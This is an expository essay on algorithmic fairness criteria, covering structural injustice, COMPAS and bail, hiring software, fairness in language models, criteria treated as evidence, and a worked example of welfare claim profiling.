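An auditor who knows how judges use a score may still not know why the groups have different scores. Fazelpour and Lipton, in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), address this question with a distinction from political philosophy. *Ideal theory* describes a perfectly just society and judges the real one by how far it falls short. *Non-ideal theory* starts from an actual injustice and asks what causes it and who should correct it. They regard most work on fairness criteria as small-scale ideal theory, in which a researcher imagines a fair world where some statistic is equal across groups, measures the gap in the real world, and adjusts the model until the gap closes.

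Equalising selection rates can harm some of the people it was meant to help. Some methods require a model to ignore gender and also to select men and women at the same rate. In a test on real data from graduate admissions in computer science, such a method met both requirements by favouring applicants whose other features were more typical of women. It helped people who wanted to study human-computer interaction, which many women already chose, and penalised those who wanted to study machine learning. Women who applied in the most male-dominated fields were therefore worse off, and later applicants had a reason to avoid those fields.

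Fazelpour and Lipton, like Binns, want to know how a gap arose. East Asian and Black students are both represented at different rates from white students in American higher education, and statistical parity treats the two disparities as the same fault. Fazelpour and Lipton point out that the disparity for East Asian students, which appears to favour them, arose despite a history of discrimination, while the disparity for Black students arose because of one.

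They also read the impossibility theorems as a reminder that we don't live in an ideal world. A lender controls only its own predictions, and changing those cannot end every disparity. This reading is helpful in many cases but does not explain all of them. Even in a just society, young people might reoffend more often than old people, and an imperfect tool would still have to violate either predictive parity or error-rate parity between age groups.

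In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) argue that ignoring structural injustice makes even the procedure unfair. Structural injustice is unfair disadvantage that social arrangements produce and for which no single decision-maker is to blame. In their example, a mortgage lender uses a model that predicts defaults accurately. Applicant A is a single mother with gaps in her employment because she had no affordable childcare. B and C are a couple in a district with underfunded schools and a polluting highway. The district was once subject to *redlining*, a practice that effectively denied loans to Black and other marginalised communities. D is just as likely to default as A, B and C but has not faced comparable disadvantages.

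The model treats A, B, C and D alike, but Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach reply that they differ, because injustice explains the risk of A, B and C but not that of D. A model that cannot represent this difference cannot follow the maxim that like cases be treated alike. Removing race from the data would not help. Formerly redlined districts have more pavement and fewer trees, so they are hotter, and even a neighbourhood's average temperature can reveal that it was redlined.

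They want the lender's staff to consider what the model leaves out. Are there options besides yes and no, such as a different interest rate? Would a refusal do more lasting damage to one applicant than to another? Might the staff themselves be biased? If the staff are reasonably certain that injustice has disadvantaged an applicant, they should offer her a more lenient rate than they would offer D. If they are unsure, they should give her the benefit of the doubt while they find out more.

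Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that a lender who must always doubt its scores can still make decisions. It can act before it has settled its beliefs, for instance by approving more loans to disadvantaged applicants and revising the policy later. But a lender that charges A less than her risk warrants has to charge someone else more or accept a lower profit, and competitors that do neither can undercut it. A law that bound all lenders, or a public subsidy, would be a more durable solution than one firm's conscience.

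Deborah Hellman makes a more modest demand. In a 2021 version of her paper, she argues that if an action will compound an earlier injustice, that is a reason against it. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Past injustice and future harm*, a report on one of her talks, describes a woman whose income is low because employers pay women less. A bank refuses her a loan because of that income. The bank did not create the pay gap and its figures are correct, but its refusal adds a second disadvantage to the first, which Hellman calls *compounding injustice*.

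An earlier draft from 2020 separates this kind of constraint from two other possible duties, to work for juster institutions and to compensate victims. The bank therefore does not have to repair the pay gap to respect the principle. The principle is also not absolute, so the bank could still refuse the loan if the woman could not repay it and would end up worse off. Hellman (2023), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, adds that better data help only when past injustice has made the records inaccurate. Here the records are accurate, so better data would not help.

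In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) object that Hellman's principle doesn't distinguish between two systems that seem morally different. One system uses historical crime data to predict where crime will occur and sends patrols there. The other has cameras spread evenly across the city. When someone reports a violent crime, it searches the footage for suspects and directs officers to the area. Because segregation and poverty have concentrated crime in minority neighbourhoods, both systems send more police there, and innocent residents face more mistaken stops. Both compound an earlier injustice, yet the predictive system seems less fair. Error rates don't explain the difference either. Loi and colleagues think the predictive system would still seem less fair if the police demanded stronger evidence from it until its false positive rate matched that of the camera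 system.

Their explanation is that the historical data are informative only because of injustice. To test a piece of evidence, one first identifies what makes it informative, then asks whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice. If it is, one imagines a similar world without the injustice and asks whether the evidence would still be informative there.

| Evidence | What makes it informative | Would it be informative without the injustice? |
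|---|---|---|
| Past crime in a segregated, neglected district | Segregation and lack of investment concentrate poverty and crime | Probably not |
| Past crime near a busy station | Crowds give thieves opportunities | Yes |
| Camera footage of a crime | The camera recorded the event | Yes |
| Diabetes, as a sign that a drug will work less well | The drug is less effective in the bodies of people with diabetes | Yes, even if injustice makes diabetes more common |
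| Low income, as a sign that a treatment will fail | Patients cannot get to appointments or store their medicine | No |

Evidence that fails the test calls for more caution when the response is a punishment or a burden, but it strengthens the case for offering help. A hospital that expects poor patients to miss appointments has more reason to provide transport, and a city that expects crime in a neglected district has more reason to install street lights.

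The test explains the policing example well but is harder to apply to criminal records, on which many risk tools rely. Loi and colleagues suggest that earlier convictions might not predict later crimes in a society without discrimination. That seems doubtful, since some people would be more impulsive than others in any society. Nobody has data from a just society, so two auditors with different theories of crime could reach opposite conclusions. Loi and colleagues reply that the test requires only reasonable confidence, not certainty. We can be reasonably confident about cameras and probably about postcodes, but much less about convictions. The test also concerns only the quality of the evidence, although being stopped because of camera footage harms an innocent resident just as much as being stopped because of a forecast.

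### The decision itself

A tool that predicted rearrests perfectly would satisfy both predictive parity and error-rate parity, because it would make no errors. With the recorded base rates in Broward County, it would flag 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants, so a court that detained everyone it flagged would jail a larger share of Black defendants. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, uses such a tool to argue that the usual criteria require too little. He attributes the difference in risk to past and present discrimination, and says that detaining people for being high-risk punishes Black communities for conditions that others forced on them.

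Green recommends deciding what reform is needed before choosing a metric. His method has three steps:

1. Ask whether the disparity reflects a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If neither is true, the ordinary criteria are appropriate.
2. Otherwise, look for reforms that would reduce the disparity itself or the harm done to people who receive a bad prediction.
3. Only then ask whether an algorithm would help.

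For bail, reducing the disparity could mean better access to education, welfare and affordable housing, all of which Green says reduce crime. Reducing the harm could mean detaining fewer people. Several American jurisdictions have stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and observed no increase in reoffending. An algorithm might still be useful for a different job. Some states, for instance, use software to speed up the removal of old criminal records.

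Green presents this as an escape from the impossibility results. The results still hold mathematically, but they matter less when a flag no longer leads to jail. If a court offered flagged defendants help with housing, a false positive would waste some money but wouldn't put anyone in jail. But if there wasn't enough help for everyone who needed it, the people the tool missed would have reason to complain, and the court's concern would become unequal false negative rates. Reform can change which errors matter most and how much is at stake, but anyone who has to ration a limited resource still has to choose between criteria.

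Narayanan, who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, asks whether it would be just to use COMPAS if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in it. One could still object that the state should not lock people up for crimes they have not committed, that defendants cannot challenge a score they do not understand, or that detention harms the communities many defendants come from. None of these objections depends on a difference between groups, so no group criterion would detect the problem.

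Anyone who judges a bail tool by these criteria alone also assumes that some level of risk justifies detention. Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, whose study Narayanan describes, asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. They concluded from the answers that even a short detention does grave harm, so only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. If they are right, equalising the error rates of a bail tool does not make its use acceptable. Their method is open to dispute, since people who have never been in jail may misjudge what it is like, but it shows that researchers can also quantify questions outside the usual criteria.

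Narayanan's other main example is hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let outsiders check whether its product predicts job performance. Some products score applicants on how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon. Journalists who tested Retorio, a tool that analyses video interviews, found that it gave much higher scores to the same video after they digitally added glasses or a bookshelf. Fazelpour and Lipton report that another vendor, pymetrics, called its system "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" based only on statistical parity.

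A hiring tool that chose applicants at random would satisfy both statistical parity and error-rate parity. If it accepted 20% of all applicants, it would on average accept 20% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified people in every group. Narayanan thinks it would still harm applicants, because it demeans them by making their prospects depend on performing tricks for a machine. Employers use such tools mostly for low-paid work in shops and call centres, so the harm falls on poorer people, but an audit of a single tool cannot show this. He also suspects that the software lets companies avoid admitting that they do not know how to hire well, in which case making it fair would leave that problem unsolved.

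He concludes, as Selbst and colleagues had, that calling an algorithm fair because of its statistics is in effect a category error. In his view, judgements of fairness should apply to the "algorithmic bureaucracy", the whole organisation that makes the decisions, including its policies, staff and software.

His own essay contains the best evidence against such a sweeping conclusion. Amazon scrapped a résumé screener after finding it was biased against women. Facebook changed how it targets advertisements, and British police changed a risk tool amid concerns that it flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. Narayanan counts these as real achievements, though he thinks they are rare. It is hard to explain what was wrong with Amazon's screener without mentioning how it treated women. He could reply that this mattered only because the screener affected who got hired. That is true, but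 it means that the statistics were incomplete, not that they measured the wrong kind of thing.

Disparity figures are less decisive when people disagree about who should correct the disparity. In 2016, white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in areas where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas for efficiency and cost. Narayanan argues that scholars can devise a fairness definition to support almost any view of how much a company must do to make up for a history of segregation, and that the public should settle the question through democratic politics.

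An engineer with a contract to build a bail tool may find all this frustrating, because she cannot end segregation or rewrite the law on detention, and somebody still has to set the threshold. Green admits that his method provides no precise roadmap and says that no programme of social reform can. That is a reasonable answer to give a legislature, but it leaves the engineer with little to do except build the tool anyway or turn down the work.

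Asking what decision a model will inform can help an engineer choose what to predict. Narayanan describes a college that wants to predict which students will drop out. One student is struggling with the coursework, and another plans to leave to start a company. They may have the same risk score, but only the first is likely to benefit from tutoring. If the engineer asks how the college will use the scores, she will see that she should instead predict who would benefit from help, which requires different data and a different model.

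### When nobody knows the use in advance

The developer of a general-purpose language model cannot ask how the client will use its score, because the model may have millions of clients and produce no score. The same model drafts emails, ranks résumés and answers questions. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that nobody can make such a model fair by the standards developed for narrower tools. Checking error-rate parity, for example, requires a population, a decision and a recorded outcome. The developer would have to specify these for every use and every group, and the requirements would differ between uses.

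Keeping the model unaware of group membership is not possible either. Its training text is full of references to gender, religion and nationality, and language models can guess a person's age, location and gender from Reddit posts. Removing the references would damage the text. Anthis and colleagues imagine a story in which Alice finds a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. Deleting "Portugal" would break the sentence, and replacing it with "a country" would remove the clue that Alice probably went to Brazil, where people also speak Portuguese.

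Criteria from web search have a different problem when applied to language models. A search engine can be fair to coffee shops in San Francisco by giving each an appropriate share of attention. But if someone asks a language model how coffee beans are roasted, the model may draw on several websites without sending the reader to any of them, so the websites receive equal exposure only because none of them receives any.

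Many existing tests of language models check only for associations, such as whether a model writes more violent text after a mention of Muslims. These tests can expose a real fault, but a model with no such associations could still be unfair when an employer uses it to sort applications. Products also often combine several models, and a developer cannot infer that the whole product is fair from the fairness of each model.

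This impossibility is weaker than the one Chouldechova and Kleinberg and colleagues proved, because it comes from the size of the task rather than a contradiction between criteria. Much of the difficulty disappears once the model is put to a specific use. A bank that lets a language model approve or reject loans has a population, a decision and, later, repayment records. It can calculate the same group criteria as for any other scoring tool, with the same gaps in the data on people it turned down. Anthis and colleagues recommend testing models in particular contexts and setting standards for what developers are responsible for. This works for organisations that know they are running a decision system, but it does little about a manager who pastes five CVs into a chatbot and asks whom to interview.

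A developer might try to cover unforeseen uses with a general rule that the model should treat all groups the same, but a blanket approach to diversity can fit a particular request badly. In February 2024, Google's Gemini varied the race and gender of people in its images even when users asked for historical soldiers and politicians who had almost all been men of European descent.

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) studies cases in which treating groups differently is correct. For instance, the American military draft applies to men but not to women, so a model that gives the same answer for both is wrong. Calling a Muslim a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl one. The paper's benchmark of 16,000 questions in eight scenarios distinguishes questions of fact, such as the one about the draft, from questions of value, such as the one about insults,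 and both from tests that only measure associations. The results for ten models indicate that difference awareness is a separate dimension of fairness, and that existing methods of reducing bias may backfire.

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) offers a more hopeful explanation for such failures. Models may be able to recognise relevant differences between groups but default to equal treatment when they have to identify those differences and make a decision in a single step. The paper splits the task so that the model first identifies the differences that matter in the situation and then decides. Across four benchmarks and ten models, this worked significantly better than asking for a decision directly, even when the researchers simulated a leak of the test material to give the direct method an advantage. The improvement suggests that the models already had at least some ability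 to recognise relevant differences. It is weaker evidence that they were using equal treatment as a shortcut, because breaking a hard question into steps can help for other reasons.

Someone also has to decide which answers count as correct. The law settles the question about the draft, and the right answer would change if Congress extended the draft to women. No comparable authority settles how much worse one insult is than another, so a model's score on questions of value partly measures how closely its answers match the views of the people who wrote the questions.

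## What are the criteria good for if they do not define fairness?

Auditors still use group criteria to test whether a system is biased, and developers build a criterion into training to find the most accurate model that satisfies it. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, points out that an auditor who calls a system unfair because it fails the test treats the criterion as necessary for fairness, while a developer who calls it fair because it passes treats the criterion as sufficient.

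Neither assumption holds. Hedden's coin example already counts against the first, and Fleisher adds the example of a city that has to decide which houses to clear of lead paint. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint in their houses. Missing a house could poison a child and treating one is cheap, so the city's system gives every house the top score. That score corresponds to different rates of lead paint for Black and white homeowners, which violates calibration, but no homeowner has a reasonable complaint.

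Fleisher challenges the second assumption with Eva's example of a bank that scores applicants by postcode alone to turn away Black applicants. Black and white applicants in the same postcode default at similar rates, so the scores are calibrated by race even though the bank discriminates on purpose. Adding more criteria does not solve the problem. *The Pokémon Theorem* proves that a model can satisfy every criterion on a finite list while the groups still differ in ways the list does not cover, though a well-chosen list limits how large the remaining difference can be.

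### Patterns that no single case shows

Some unfairness becomes visible only when someone compares many cases, which is one reason to keep calculating these statistics. *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness* (Beigang, 2022) gives a small example. A tool scores former offenders only by where they live, 0.2 in area 1 and 0.8 in area 2. The authorities closely monitor anyone who scores above 0.7.

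| | White | Non-white |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 4 |
| People who reoffend | 2 | 2 |
| People in area 2, and so monitored | 1 | 3 |
| Average score | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Average score of those who do not reoffend | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The authorities monitor one non-white resident of area 2 who does not reoffend. Nothing in that person's file looks discriminatory, because a white neighbour would have received the same score. The disparity appears only in the group averages, and different base rates cannot explain it because both groups reoffend equally often. Eight people are too few to rule out chance, so a real auditor would need the same pattern in a much larger sample.

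Statistics can also reveal a disparity before anyone understands its cause, which *Causal Humility* (2026) identifies as their main value. ProPublica found the gap in false positive rates using only scores and arrest records, without access to the secret COMPAS formula. This dispute would hardly have begun without such figures, although Narayanan may be right that they often have only a loose connection to what happens to people.

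Hinsch goes further and makes the pattern part of what discrimination is. In his view, a lone employer who refuses to hire women treats them unfairly but does not commit the specific wrong of discrimination, because they can easily find work elsewhere. Most people would still call this discrimination, but Hinsch is right that the harm depends on how many other employers do the same, which matters for software that many firms buy. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified women. If their mistakes are independent, only about 3 qualified women in 10,000 are rejected by all five. If they all use the same tool, they could all reject the same 20%. An audit of any one employer would find the same 20% error rate in both cases.

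### Criteria as evidence

Fleisher proposes that violating a criterion can be evidence that a system is unfair, and satisfying it can be evidence that the system is fair. Neither is proof. A suspect's fingerprints on a murder weapon are evidence of guilt, although a murderer could have worn gloves, and someone else could have stolen the suspect's weapon and used it. Counterexamples therefore do not make the criteria useless.

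On this account, an auditor starts with the moral principles that apply to the decision and what she knows about the setting. She uses these to work out what results a fair system would produce, then compares those results with the actual ones. If they differ, either she has misunderstood the setting or the system does not respect the principles.

Further facts can explain the evidence away or provide stronger evidence that outweighs it. For example, an auditor might find that a college's scores are miscalibrated by race, then explain this away on learning that the college deliberately favours applicants from a group it used to exclude. Fleisher assumes that such policies can be fair. The impossibility results are less of a problem if the criteria are treated as evidence, because two criteria can both provide evidence even if no system can satisfy both.

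### When is a gap in false positives strong evidence?

Fleisher assumes that the strength of evidence depends on how likely the result would be if the hypothesis were true. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an auditor initially thinks a tool is as likely to be unfair as fair. If base rates are equal, perhaps 80% of unfair tools and 10% of fair ones would have a large gap in false positive rates. Finding such a gap raises the probability that the tool is unfair from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%. If base rates differ widely, fair tools will usually have a gap too. If 95% of unfair tools and 90% of fair ones have one, finding a gap raises the probability only to about 51%.

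Fleisher's example of weak evidence is a credit score that consumers use to judge whether they can afford a loan. They need the score to mean the same thing for everyone, so a fair tool should be calibrated. If repayment rates differ between groups, a calibrated tool will have unequal false positive rates, so an auditor learns nothing new by finding them.

The evidence can also be weak because the error does little harm. Fleisher borrows a case from the philosopher Clinton Castro in which a court gives free anger management counselling to defendants at high risk of violence. Men commit more violent offences, so men who would not have offended are offered counselling more often than women who would not have, but few of these men would have grounds to complain.

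A false positive in a bail decision can jail someone who would not have reoffended. Fleisher therefore considers the COMPAS gap strong evidence of unfairness, enough to outweigh the tool's calibration. He also treats the unequal rates of rearrest as evidence of injustice, because they reflect unequal opportunities, biased policing or both.

This argument is more convincing about the justice system than about the software. COMPAS was close to calibrated and the recorded base rates differed, so the reasoning that dismisses the gap in the credit example applies here too, with unequal base rates accounting for much of the gap. The gap is more serious than in credit scoring because people can be jailed, but that does not make it better evidence of a fault in the tool.

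Fleisher could accept much of this, since he does not think anyone can judge a tool's fairness apart from the society that uses it. But if a county learns only that its system is unfair in this broad sense, it still does not know whether to change the tool, the policing or the bail law.

### Why passing a calibration test proves little

The same reasoning applies to good results. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, show that ordinary training, which only tries to reduce prediction errors, often produces calibrated scores without any fairness constraint. They define the calibration gap as the average distance between a person's score and the actual outcome rate among people with the same score in the same group. If the model is trained on squared error, this gap is at most

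4 × √(L − L*)

where L is the model's average squared error and L* is the error of the best possible predictor that knows both the person's features and their group. A model whose error is within 0.0001 of the best possible therefore has a calibration gap of at most 0.04.

Liu and colleagues also trained models on the Broward County data and another standard data set. The scores were fairly close to calibrated for many groups, even when the model did not use the group attribute. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites a similar result for calibration across many groups at once. On some benchmark tasks, ordinary calibration methods did better than setting data aside for a separate correction step.

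A company that advertises calibrated scores may therefore have shown little more than that its model is reasonably accurate. Failing the test is more informative. The usual guarantee of calibration does not hold when group membership affects the outcome but cannot be inferred from the features, or when the model is too simple to capture the pattern, so a large calibration gap gives an auditor specific causes to look for. Unlike calibration, error-rate parity does not usually follow from accuracy. Liu and colleagues prove that if base rates differ and outcomes are hard to predict, a model that gets close to the best possible accuracy must violate it.

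### Changing the number without changing the system

Fleisher is more sceptical about building criteria into training. If a criterion is only evidence of fairness, a developer can improve the evidence without making the system fairer. Fleisher calls this "news management", a term from the philosopher David Lewis. For instance, a developer could equalise the false positive rates in Broward County by giving white defendants higher scores. This would have flagged about 319 more white defendants who had no new arrest, without helping any Black defendant.

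Constraints can still help when they correct the cause of the problem. If women's scores are too high because the training data contained few women, recalibrating the scores removes a real error. The criterion alone does not show why a disparity exists, and a developer needs to know that before deciding whether to train the model to remove it.

### Does the context decide which criterion applies?

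Fleisher's main rivals are *contextualists*, who hold that each criterion is a requirement of fairness, but only in some contexts. They might require error-rate parity in bail decisions, for example, and calibration in lending. Fleisher agrees that the choice of test should depend on the context, but he denies that every fair system in that context must pass the chosen test.

One of his objections is that contextualists multiply kinds of fairness to rescue a set of formulas, when a theory of fairness should rest on independent moral arguments. This objection has less force against a version he considers among the most plausible, the principle of "fair equality of chances", which Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023) defend in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*. Roughly, it requires that equally deserving people have the same chance of an advantage whatever group they belong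 to. "Deserving" covers anything that justifies different treatment, such as need or effort. The principle stays the same, and the context determines which criterion expresses it.

Fleisher also objects that he can construct counterexamples within a single context. Suppose a school gives money to students who would otherwise drop out, and error-rate parity seems to be the right test. Another school runs the same programme but also directs money to Black students to redress past wrongs. A larger share of the Black students who would have stayed anyway receive money, so false positive rates are unequal, yet Fleisher considers the programme fair. An auditor who did not know about the policy would still be right to investigate the gap. Fleisher concludes that a criterion can be the right test in a context without being a requirement there.

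Contextualists have a better reply than Fleisher allows. If past wrongs give some students a stronger claim to the money, need is no longer the only thing that makes a student deserving, so the context has changed by the theory's own standard. Fleisher also suggests a school that pays every student, but this is not a counterexample to error-rate parity, because the false positive rate would be 100% and the false negative rate zero in both groups. But with the contextualist reply, the more a context includes, the less an auditor can learn from the theory before she investigates the case.

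Fleisher considers a third view, that unequal error rates in themselves make a system somewhat less fair, rather than only being a sign of unfairness. He replies that the same figures can result from oppression, negligence or something harmless, and that the wrong lies in those causes. On the third view, equalising the Broward rates by flagging more white defendants would improve the system in at least one respect, but on Fleisher's view it might achieve nothing.

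### The case for one fixed test

Both the evidence view and contextualism allow self-serving choices. If several criteria are equally valid, a company can pick whichever its product passes. Hinsch calls this "fairness shopping" and worries about it under the EU's AI Act, which relies partly on companies certifying their own systems. He argues for a single test of procedural fairness, equal predictive values across groups. In 2023 he favoured a measure based on error rates, but he now considers that a mistake.

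Hinsch's first argument is about what people know when they use a score. The false positive rate describes people who will not have the target outcome, but a lender does not know who they are. The lender does know who has been flagged, and Hinsch thinks a sound estimate of the risk of error must use all available information. For a flagged person, that risk is 1 − PPV. Hinsch grants that airline passengers may know they are not carrying bombs, but denies that security staff must always act on what passengers know about themselves.

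His second argument is that unequal error rates are ambiguous. They may be due to different base rates or to worse predictions for one group, and an auditor has to check predictive values to find out which.

Hinsch thinks a tool with equal predictive values can still be unjust in other respects. He places these under *distributive justice*, which for him covers whether the burdens on individuals are proportionate and whether the overall distribution in society is just. A credit score based only on borrowing history may disadvantage young people because they have none. A low score for frequent moves may hurt a poor person much more than a well-paid professional. He leaves the acceptable limits to common sense and a fair political process.

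Hinsch's argument about information depends on when one asks the question. In the invented groups used earlier to derive the impossibility result, 75% of flags were correct in both groups. But before anyone is scored, a member of group A has a 15% chance of being wrongly flagged, and a member of group B has a 7.5% chance. Hinsch sets such figures aside because they leave out who was flagged. A legislature deciding whether to allow the tool cannot use that information, however, because nobody has been flagged yet.

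Predictive values can be ambiguous too. They differed between Hedden's two rooms even though the method and the base rates were the same, so fairness does not require equal predictive values either.

A regulator could still impose the criterion as a rule, much as a speed limit is useful even though some drivers could safely exceed it. The rule would stop companies from choosing their own test, but it might not change their products, since COMPAS nearly met the criterion without satisfying its critics.

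### Separating predictions from decisions

Beigang also distinguishes biased predictions, which are systematically wrong about a group, from unjust decisions, which distribute a benefit or burden on the wrong basis. In the monitoring example, he would improve the predictions and keep the threshold unchanged.

In his other example, a university uses school grades to predict which of eight applicants will succeed, and all its predictions are correct. It admits two of the four applicants without dyslexia but only one of the four with it. If one believes that dyslexia should not affect access to university, better predictions cannot solve this problem, but a different threshold for dyslexic applicants might.

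This distinction deals with several counterexamples. Critics often reject statistical parity because even a perfect predictor would violate it. Beigang replies that parity is a standard for distributing goods, not for judging predictions. The distinction also applies to Fleisher's lead paint case, where giving every house the top score amounts to a decision to treat them all, not a prediction that they all contain lead.

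But the distinction does not settle which criterion predictions should meet. Hinsch requires equal predictive values, whereas Beigang uses error-rate parity in his examples and leaves the general question open. Beigang's examples do not show which criterion is right, because the monitoring tool fails both and the university's predictions pass both. Base rates are equal in the first case and prediction is perfect in the second, and these are the two exceptions to the impossibility results.

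In a later paper, *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, Beigang (2023) tries to remove the conflict by *matching*, a statistical method that compares people in one group only with similar people in the other. Fleisher objects that the method depends on idealised assumptions that real cases often do not meet. Matching also shares some of the difficulties of individual fairness, since someone has to decide which people are similar.

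### Putting the consequences into the model

The criteria discussed so far do not specify how much harm an error does. Penn and Patty (2026) argue in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* that such "context-free" criteria therefore give little guidance on trade-offs. Choosing which criterion to sacrifice is like deciding whether a false alarm is worse than a miss. The answer depends on how much harm each error does and on how people will respond to the system.

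They therefore drop the assumption that base rates are fixed. In their model, each person chooses whether to comply with a rule, such as reporting income truthfully, and an imperfect classifier then makes a favourable or unfavourable decision. Let c be the person's cost of complying and r the *stakes*, meaning how much better off the favourable decision leaves them. The person complies if

c ≤ r × (TPR − FPR)

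where TPR is the chance of a favourable decision for people who comply and FPR the chance for people who do not. Higher stakes make more people comply. An institution can therefore equalise the error rates first and then adjust the stakes until both groups comply equally often. With equal base rates, error-rate parity and predictive parity can hold together.

Penn and Patty work through three cases, each with a different distribution of costs.

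| | Compliance without incentives (X, Y) | Stakes | Resulting compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs are uniformly higher in Y | 50%, 16% | None for X, positive for Y | 50% in both |
| Costs are higher on average in Y but vary less | 50%, 16% | Equal and positive | 84% in both |
| Costs are lower on average in Y and vary less | 50%, 84% | Equal but negative | 16% in both |

In the first case, equal base rates require unequal stakes, so the same decision has different consequences for members of different groups. In the second, strong incentives raise compliance in both groups without unequal treatment. In the third, equal stakes can equalise the groups only by penalising people who comply, which would defeat the purpose of most rules.

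The model fits tax compliance and eligibility for benefits better than medical diagnosis or past crimes, which people cannot change in response to a classifier. An agency would also need to know the distribution of compliance costs in each group, which it usually cannot observe. Penn and Patty present their method as a proof that the criteria can be reconciled, not as a recommendation. A tax office that used it might have to fine one ethnic group more than another for the same violation, and many people would find that harder to accept than unequal error rates.

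## How should a fairness definition be chosen for a system in use?

Whoever sets a model's threshold also determines, deliberately or not, which group statistics will be equal. Binns thinks an organisation should be able to justify its fairness measure by pointing to the sources of unfairness in the setting where it uses the model. Seven questions can help it do that. Their order matters because an early answer can make later questions unnecessary.

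| Question | Answers that favour a criterion | Answers that favour none |
|---|---|---|
| Should this decision rest on prediction at all? | "Yes" only leads to the next question | No: equal statistics would not make the model acceptable |
| What is the decision for? | Spreading a burden or benefit evenly: statistical parity. Making each check equally productive: predictive parity | Punishing people for what they might do |
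| How was the target outcome recorded? | In the same way for everyone: any criterion can be tested. Unreliably: only statistical parity can | It measures the wrong thing: choose another target |
| Why do base rates differ? | Choices people are responsible for: calibration. Unjust conditions: statistical parity, sometimes | Faulty records: correct them first |
| What does each error cost the person? | A wrong flag does harm: equal false positive rates. A miss does harm: equal false negative rates | The harm is too grave at any rate |
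| Which facts about a person can the system not see? | Facts common in one group: compare error rates | Facts peculiar to one person: ask the person |
| Who decides, and who can object? | Whichever criterion the people affected can accept for good reasons | Nobody outside the project can object |

### Should the city predict, and what for?

A hypothetical city uses a model to flag benefit claims for investigation. The target outcome is an incorrect claim, and the claimants belong to the invented groups A and B from the derivation of the impossibility result. The city has recorded 600 of A's 1,000 claims and 300 of B's as incorrect. The model flags 600 claims in A and 300 in B, and 75% of the flags in each group are right. The model satisfies predictive parity but not error-rate parity.

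The city could instead investigate 450 claims chosen at random from each group. This would satisfy statistical parity and error-rate parity, but the city could expect to find 405 incorrect claims, compared with the 675 the model finds. Some critics think a government should accept that loss. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) concludes from more than ten years of research that risk profiling has systematically led to human rights violations, particularly in law enforcement, social security and migration. In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (2023), a committee convened by the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit took a milder view, advising that a city may use profiling to select welfare recipients for re-examination, but only under strict conditions.

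Checking everyone is not necessarily kinder than checking only some people, because it spreads the burden equally but also makes it as large as possible. Until 2007, for example, Amsterdam's welfare department visited every applicant at home, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

If the city decides to predict, the right criterion depends on what an investigation is for. Algorithm Audit's committee would allow more profiling variables if the re-examination were meant to offer help rather than to act on suspicion. If a flag brings help, the city should compare false negative rates, as a court would if it offered housing to flagged defendants. If the aim is to find errors and investigators' time is scarce, predictive parity fits, because it makes a visit equally likely to be justified in either group. Statistical parity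 suits a burden that everyone ought to share, but it can be absurd where needs differ. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Dutch human rights institute, gives the example of breast cancer screening, where it is easy to justify inviting far more women than men.

### How did the outcome get into the records?

Somebody has to judge whether a claim is incorrect, and that judgement becomes the outcome the model learns to predict. Weerts asks how an agency distinguishes fraud from a mistake. People whose first language is not Dutch may make more mistakes on Dutch forms, so a loose definition of fraud may label more of their claims as fraudulent. Her best-known example is an American system that allocated extra medical care by using the predicted cost of care as a proxy for need. Because hospitals and insurers spent less on patients of colour, those patients got lower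 scores than white patients who were equally ill. Predicting something else, such as the number of chronic conditions, made the scores less skewed.

Uneven checking can also distort a record. When Dutch officials checking student grants selected students by hand for home visits, they chose those with a non-European migration background six times as often as others.

Suppose the city in the example discovers that its inspectors checked group A more heavily, and that 200 of A's 600 recorded positives exist only for that reason. The inspectors searched A's files until they found something, and recorded trivial slips that they would have ignored in group B. The model learned from those records and flagged 150 of the 200 claims. The city now reclassifies all 200 claims as correct.

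| | A, as recorded | A, without the 200 slips | B, as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims | 600 | 400 | 300 |
| of which flagged | 450 | 300 | 225 |
| Correct claims | 400 | 600 | 700 |
| of which flagged | 150 | 300 | 75 |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| False positive rate | 37.5% | 50% | 10.7% |

The model and its flags are the same as before, but the system no longer satisfies predictive parity. Half of the flags in group A are wrong, compared with a quarter in group B. An auditor with only the original records would have wrongly concluded that the system satisfies predictive parity.

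Heavier checking does not always call for this correction. The 200 claims might contain real errors of a kind that inspectors missed in group B because they hardly checked there. In that case, B's figures would need correcting, not A's. If 100 of the B claims recorded as correct actually contained errors, and the model had flagged 25 of them, B's predictive value would rise to 83% and its false negative rate to 37.5%. The city would then be missing a larger share of the errors in B than in A. It could find out which explanation is right by having inspectors check a random sample of claims from both groups under the same instructions.

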